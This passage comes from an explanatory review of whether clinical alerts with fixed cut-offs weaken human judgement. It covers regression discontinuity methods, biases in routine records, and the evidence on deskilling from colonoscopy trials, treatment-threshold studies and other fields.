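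The method requires that nobody can push cases across the cut-off. If a nurse repeated borderline blood pressure readings until they avoided an alert, too many patients would fall on one side, and they would probably not be a random selection. Gallo and colleagues tested for such bunching and found none, which is unsurprising for a score that combines 31 measurements.

A subtler difficulty arises when a patient's score changes during the stay. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score, but *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) points out that this choice affects the result. A patient whose score would have reached 80 without treatment may get an alert at 66, respond to treatment and never score higher. She is then treated as borderline and compared with untreated patients whose scores peaked at 64. Gallo and colleagues expected this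 to make the benefit look smaller, and they saw little delay between patients' first score of 65 or more and their highest.

Staff don't always act on an alert, and they often act without one. For such cases, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in treatment. If the share of patients reviewed rises by 45 percentage points at the cut-off and the share with bad outcomes falls by 9, then review prevented a bad outcome in about 20% (9 ÷ 45) of the patients who were reviewed because of the alert. This estimate assumes that the alert affects outcomes only through reviews and never deters staff from a review they would otherwise have done.

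These results apply only near the cut-off. A nurse might copy the alert for borderline patients and still use excellent judgement about a patient at 95, well away from it.

### When the records give the wrong answer

Routine records can make a nurse's skill appear to change when it has not. For example, among 1,000 patients, a nurse whose own judgements match the results in the example ward would flag 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 others. The table shows how her skill would appear in four sets of records.

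| What the records show | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient's true condition | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Treatment prevents the illness in half of the ill patients she flags | 67% | 11% | 1.7 |
| Staff test everyone she flags and a quarter of the rest, and the analyst leaves out untested patients | 94% | 31% | 2.1 |
| Staff do the same tests, but the analyst counts untested patients as healthy | 94% | 10% | 2.8 |

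In the second row, eight of her correct warnings look like false alarms because the treatment worked. Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, suspect that something similar happened at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance there, although low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding. Age predicted death far better. One possible reason is that doctors can treat bleeding but not age. The comparison doesn't prove this, but it would be a mistake to ignore a bleeding patient and visit the oldest one because age is the better predictor.

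Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated alerts whose real accuracy never changed. When the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%. Their correction adds back the cases that treatment prevented. In the example, the nurse's apparent positive predictive value is 8 ÷ 114, or 7%, and adding back the eight prevented cases raises it to 14%. Knowing that treatment prevented eight cases requires a reliable estimate of its effect. The alternative is to withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, which is hard to defend once the alerts are part of normal care. For testing a nurse, it may be easier to have experts judge from the records how ill each patient was at the time, without telling them what the nurse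 thought or whether there was an alert.

Selective checking causes the errors in the last two rows. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the pattern in the third row, where sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low because only people with a positive result get the definitive test. The fourth row is more likely to mislead a study of lost skill. Before the hospital introduces alerts, staff may test only a quarter of the patients whom the nurse does not flag, so most of her misses stay hidden and her d′ looks like 2.8. If alerts then prompt tests on all the ill patients she misses, her d′ appears to fall to 2.1. She would seem to have lost a good deal of skill, although only the selection of patients for testing had changed.

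The remedy is to test everyone, or to test the flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. In the example, a random quarter of the unflagged patients would include on average one ill patient and about 220 healthy ones. By counting each of them four times, the analyst recovers the true rates of 80% and 10%. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on tuberculosis screening, recommends either approach. The test also has to be good enough. In one study that the paper cites, a routine test of a single sputum sample found only 7 of 23 cases.

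Changes in the mix of patients can also look like lost skill, for example when software takes over the obvious cases. Seeded cases avoid this problem because the researcher controls their difficulty.

### Which measure to use

The table includes two measures from earlier sections, for information lost at the cut-off and for evidence that the score leaves out.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Have people become worse at telling dangerous from harmless cases? | Change in d′ or AUC without alerts, minus the change in a group that never had them |
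| Have they become more cautious? | Change in c without alerts |
| Does the alert help while it is on? | d′ with alerts compared with d′ without, for example in a crossover |
| Do people and the alert together beat the alert alone? | d′ with alerts compared with the alert's own d′ on the same cases |
| Do people copy the cut-off? | Jump in their decisions at the cut-off |
| Does the alert change what happens to borderline patients? | Jump in outcomes at the cut-off |
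| Does the cut-off discard useful information? | AUC or bits for the full score compared with the alert |
| Do people have evidence that the score leaves out? | Whether their decisions predict outcomes among cases with equal scores |

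## Evidence on whether alerts weaken human discrimination

People who say that alerts weaken judgement may mean three different things. A nurse might follow a wrong alert that she would have rejected if assessing the patient alone. She might adopt the alert's cut-off as her own rule and apply it even when there is no alert. Or she might become worse at telling ill patients from well ones, and stay worse after the hospital removes the alert. Only the third is a lasting loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) drew wide attention to it by reporting that doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics had started to use it than before.

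### Following a wrong alert

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, describes an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) in which some people had a faultless aid and others had one that sometimes failed. People with the faultless aid relied on it completely and checked no other information. People whose aid sometimes failed trusted it less, and those who caught its mistakes had checked other information.

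Some of the evidence from clinicians comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while software marks possible polyps. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022), this software reduced how far doctors' eyes travelled and made the doctors more likely to mistake normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov describe the experiment in a letter about the Budzyń study, published alongside one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

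People can also miss things because they expect a machine to catch them. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in which doctors detected less well when they expected AI support.

Less experienced clinicians may depend more on an aid. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found that polyp-detection software helped seven inexperienced doctors but made no clear difference to six experienced ones. They measured the software's overall benefit but not how often each group followed its mistakes.

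Even someone who uses an aid perfectly will follow some of its mistakes. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, a person who uses the aid ideally lowers her overall false-alarm rate from 58% to 45%. But she wrongly reports danger in 79% of the harmless cases where the aid gives a false alert, compared with 21% of those where it is silent. If an experiment included only the aid's false alerts, she would seem to do worse with the aid, although she makes fewer errors overall.

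These experiments compared people with and without an aid, or with better and worse aids, so they can't show whether a fixed cut-off makes people more likely to follow an aid when it is wrong. It plausibly could, because most false alerts in the example ward concern patients with only a 6% chance of being ill, and a nurse who saw the scores would have a reason to doubt those alerts. However, Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when the aid showed how strong its evidence was.

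### Adopting the cut-off as a rule

A doctor who has adopted a cut-off will treat patients just above it differently from patients just below it, as many doctors seem to do when patients turn 40. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in hospital death records. For each measurement, their model estimates a curve showing how much it adds to a patient's risk of death after allowing for the others. The model builds these curves from small steps, so they can show sudden jumps that a smoother model would miss. The researchers searched the curves for jumps and for places where the risk falls as the measurement gets worse.

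The first dataset covered pneumonia patients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Measurements included blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys don't clear it. The risk of death rose steeply between 30 and 40 milligrams per decilitre, then stayed level up to 80. A caption in the paper puts this bend at 35. Without treatment, the risk should keep rising smoothly, so the researchers suspect that doctors began treating patients differently at around 40. The bend was sharper for men than for women.

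A treatment rule could cause a jump in the curve of recorded risk. Suppose the untreated risk of death is 10% at a reading of 40, treatment halves it, and doctors treat everyone at 40 or above. The recorded risk will then drop from 10% to 5% at 40. Patients at 39 would presumably also have benefited from treatment, so the cut-off is too high. If doctors instead started treatment at the reading where it begins to do more good than harm, treated and untreated patients would have the same risk there and the curve would have no jump. A jump is therefore a sign that the cut-off is in the wrong place, rather than that using a cut-off is itself a problem. Treatment can also have drawbacks other than deaths, which might justify a higher cut-off.

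Lengerich and colleagues also used three sets of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, covering three decades. The sharp rise in risk linked to blood urea nitrogen shrank considerably over time, and the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 faded, although one at 80 remained. In the newest records, the risk linked to creatinine, another sign of kidney trouble, was highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and lower for patients with worse readings. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. These treatment records make the explanation more convincing than data on deaths alone would.

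The risk could be lower at high creatinine readings because the patients are different, even if doctors follow no cut-off. A patient with long-standing kidney disease can live with a very high level for years, while a patient at 4 may have kidneys that failed this week. Some jumps may also come from sparse data. The researchers tried to identify these jumps by refitting the model to repeated random samples of the patients.

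One of their examples also fits the treatment explanation poorly. Among the pneumonia patients, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure was below 80. If doctors started an effective treatment at that point, the risk should have dropped.

The way researchers analyse their data can also create apparent thresholds. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* argues that published cut-offs often mark the middle of the group studied. This is less of a problem for Lengerich and colleagues, who drew the whole risk curve, but it gives reason to doubt that a familiar cut-off marks a real change in the body. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that doctors do not use risk thresholds to make decisions, and that the thresholds they state differ from those at which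 they treat.

*Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the research, linked the creatinine pattern to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. The main text of the 2025 paper does not repeat this figure, and relying on it would be unwise while the cause of the pattern is uncertain.

Even if doctors did follow these round numbers, they may not have learned them from alerts. Two common intensive care scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a step at a creatinine level of 3.5, and doctors also learn limits from guidelines and colleagues. A doctor who follows a written limit may still be able to rank patients very well. If the jump at a cut-off remained after the hospital switched the alert off, that would be stronger evidence that the alert had taught staff the cut-off.

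### Unaided detection after AI arrived

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four clinics in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction so that doctors could get used to the software.

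The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one cancer or adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

| | Before the software | After, software off | After, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. It occurred at all four clinics, ranging from less than one point to 12 points.

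The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how well doctors find them. Suppose 40% of patients had adenomas before doctors started using the software. Doctors would then have been detecting adenomas in 71% of those patients, which gives an overall detection rate of 28.4%. If that 71% fell to 56%, the overall rate would fall to 22.4%. The overall rate would also fall to 22.4% if doctors still detected adenomas in 71% of the patients who had them, but only 31.5% of the new patients did.

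The patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, and the median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, so age could still have affected the result. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because based on the figures in Pedersen and colleagues' trial, a three-year drop in age would lower the detection rate by only about two percentage points, even without adjustment. Other differences between the two groups of patients could have had a larger effect.

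The results with the software on are another reason to suspect that a difference in the patients lowered detection. An earlier trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, which would take a rate of 28.4% to about 34%. The actual rate with the software on was 25.3%, about a quarter lower than expected, while the unaided rate fell by about a fifth. Both rates would fall by similar proportions if the patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors searched less carefully whether the software was on or off.

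The decline was also concentrated among a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them among the women's patients. Budzyń and colleagues note that the clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest declines. This could be partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that doesn't easily explain why the average fell.

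If the doctors did become less effective, the study can't show whether they lost discrimination. The detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so the doctors may instead have raised their criterion for what to remove. They may also have searched for less time, but the researchers had no data on inspection times to check this. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said in an interview that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently. The researchers also did not test whether the decline was reversible.

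### What critics and the researchers say

Van de Sande and colleagues interpret the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that when software reliably finds polyps, doctors practise finding them less and may pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each polyp. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. They also write that the study shows reallocation is already happening, but this goes beyond the evidence because the study did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else.

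Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the study could have missed part of the loss because its detection rate excluded sessile serrated lesions, which look very different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for well-designed trials.

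They also point out that if using the software makes doctors worse without it, trials that switch it on and off will exaggerate its benefit. The software seemed to help when compared with the Polish doctors' 22.4% on days when it was off, but not when compared with their original 28.4%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about lost skill only in the Polish study. The review adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations for the result, since the study compared autumn with winter. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that Mori told *Nature* more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

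### A trial that took the software away

Mori also worked on the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without polyp-detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

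| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group was significantly better or worse after its removal than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' rate appears to have stayed higher mostly because three of them with low starting rates performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the improvement almost disappeared.

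This is reassuring, but it does not contradict the Polish result. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software also did not noticeably help these doctors while it was on, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

The studies also differed in when they measured unaided detection. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had formed a habit of relying on the software, and their ability to recognise polyps may have been intact.

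The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used the software. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and they might have improved through ordinary practice in that time. A lack of improvement could therefore hide some harm, although earlier research found that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies.

The measure also has a weakness, because doctors estimated polyp size by eye and the rate did not require laboratory confirmation. A doctor who became more willing to report large polyps would seem to detect more. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, when they use AI. Some of the inexperienced doctors' improvement could likewise come from a lower criterion for reporting polyps.

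Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after a clinic introduced such software. Doctors with high detection rates even improved faster. Over three years, however, other causes of improvement could have offset some loss of skill.

In both the Polish and Norwegian studies, doctors worked either with software that marked suspicious areas or without it. Neither study compared these marks with a continuous display of how suspicious each area looked. Any loss could therefore have come from having help at all, rather than from the cut-off.

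### Pilots, accountants and programmers

The evidence of lost skill in aviation mostly concerns automation that flies the aircraft. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the needles* by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Pilots who use an autopilot get less practice at flying by hand. TCAS, however, leaves the pilot to look for other traffic, and on most flights it gives no instruction to manoeuvre. The loss of hand-flying skill is therefore weak evidence that collision alerts make pilots worse at judging which aircraft are dangerous.

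Pilots can also become less attentive to the automation itself. Swanson describes a 1995 report of a pilot who trusted the cockpit automation too much and did not notice that the autopilot was failing. The case shows how a pilot can miss a problem while the automation is on, but it isn't evidence that he had become less able to recognise one.

Office work provides a clearer example of skill lost through lack of practice. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. After losing it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to a lasting loss than anything the colonoscopy studies found. But the system had done those tasks for the accountants, whereas a nurse with a sepsis alert still assesses patients every day and so gets much more practice.

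An aid can also stop people from acquiring a skill. Lenharo reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The assistant could supply much of the answer and an alert gives only a warning, but trainee nurses could still have a similar problem if they checked for an alert before forming their own opinion.

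### Aids that teach

An aid could also improve unaided judgement by showing people which cases to examine more closely. Swanson cites Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), who found that people trained with an automated aid performed better after it was removed than people who had never had it. Their results suggest that cues pointing to a possible target could help train baggage screeners.

Swanson tested whether the type of aid affects learning. At the University of Illinois, 115 students looked at images of five shapes that stood for human cells. They saw each image for two seconds, then decided whether it contained an abnormal cell. Half the images contained one, which was more distorted than the other cells. In the first 150 trials, four of the five groups got advice just before each image. In the last 50 trials, everyone worked without advice.

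All four aids had a d′ of 2. The yes-or-no aid gave a verdict every time, while the graded aids gave none when the evidence fell between their two cut-offs.

| Aid | Share of images with a verdict | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 100% | 84% |
| Graded, cut-offs close together | 82% | 90% |
| Graded, cut-offs further apart | 64% | 94% |
| Graded, cut-offs furthest apart | 47% | 96% |

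Students with an aid did better than those without one while the aid was on. The graded aids seemed slightly better than the yes-or-no aid, but the difference could have been due to chance. After the aids were gone, no groups differed significantly, although the students who had used aids scored slightly higher than those who had always worked alone.

With the widest cut-offs, the graded aids gave students no verdict on more than half of the images, but students who had to decide those for themselves did not end up clearly better than those who had a verdict every time. Swanson cites research by Schmidt and Bjork (1992) suggesting that people learn less when they get too much guidance, so the graded aids might have been expected to teach more.

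The experiment is some evidence against large effects over a short period. Each group had only 23 students, and 50 images are too few to measure anyone's discrimination precisely. If the students' real skill varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 in d′, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was about 0.5 or larger. The students were also beginners with little skill to lose, and a single session can't show what years of work with an alert would do.

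No published study seems to have varied only the cut-off and then tested unaided skill. Swanson's experiment comes closest, because every aid had the same discrimination and students worked without an aid at the end. But all the aids used fixed cut-offs, and the graded ones also gave fewer verdicts. A direct test would measure unaided skill before and after a period of work in three groups: one that saw a score as a number, one that saw the same score only as a yes-or-no alert, and one that had no aid. If the alert group lost more discrimination than the number group, the cut-off would be the cause. If both lost the same amount relative to the unaided group, the cause would be reliance on help in general. Repeating the unaided test some weeks later would show whether the loss persisted.
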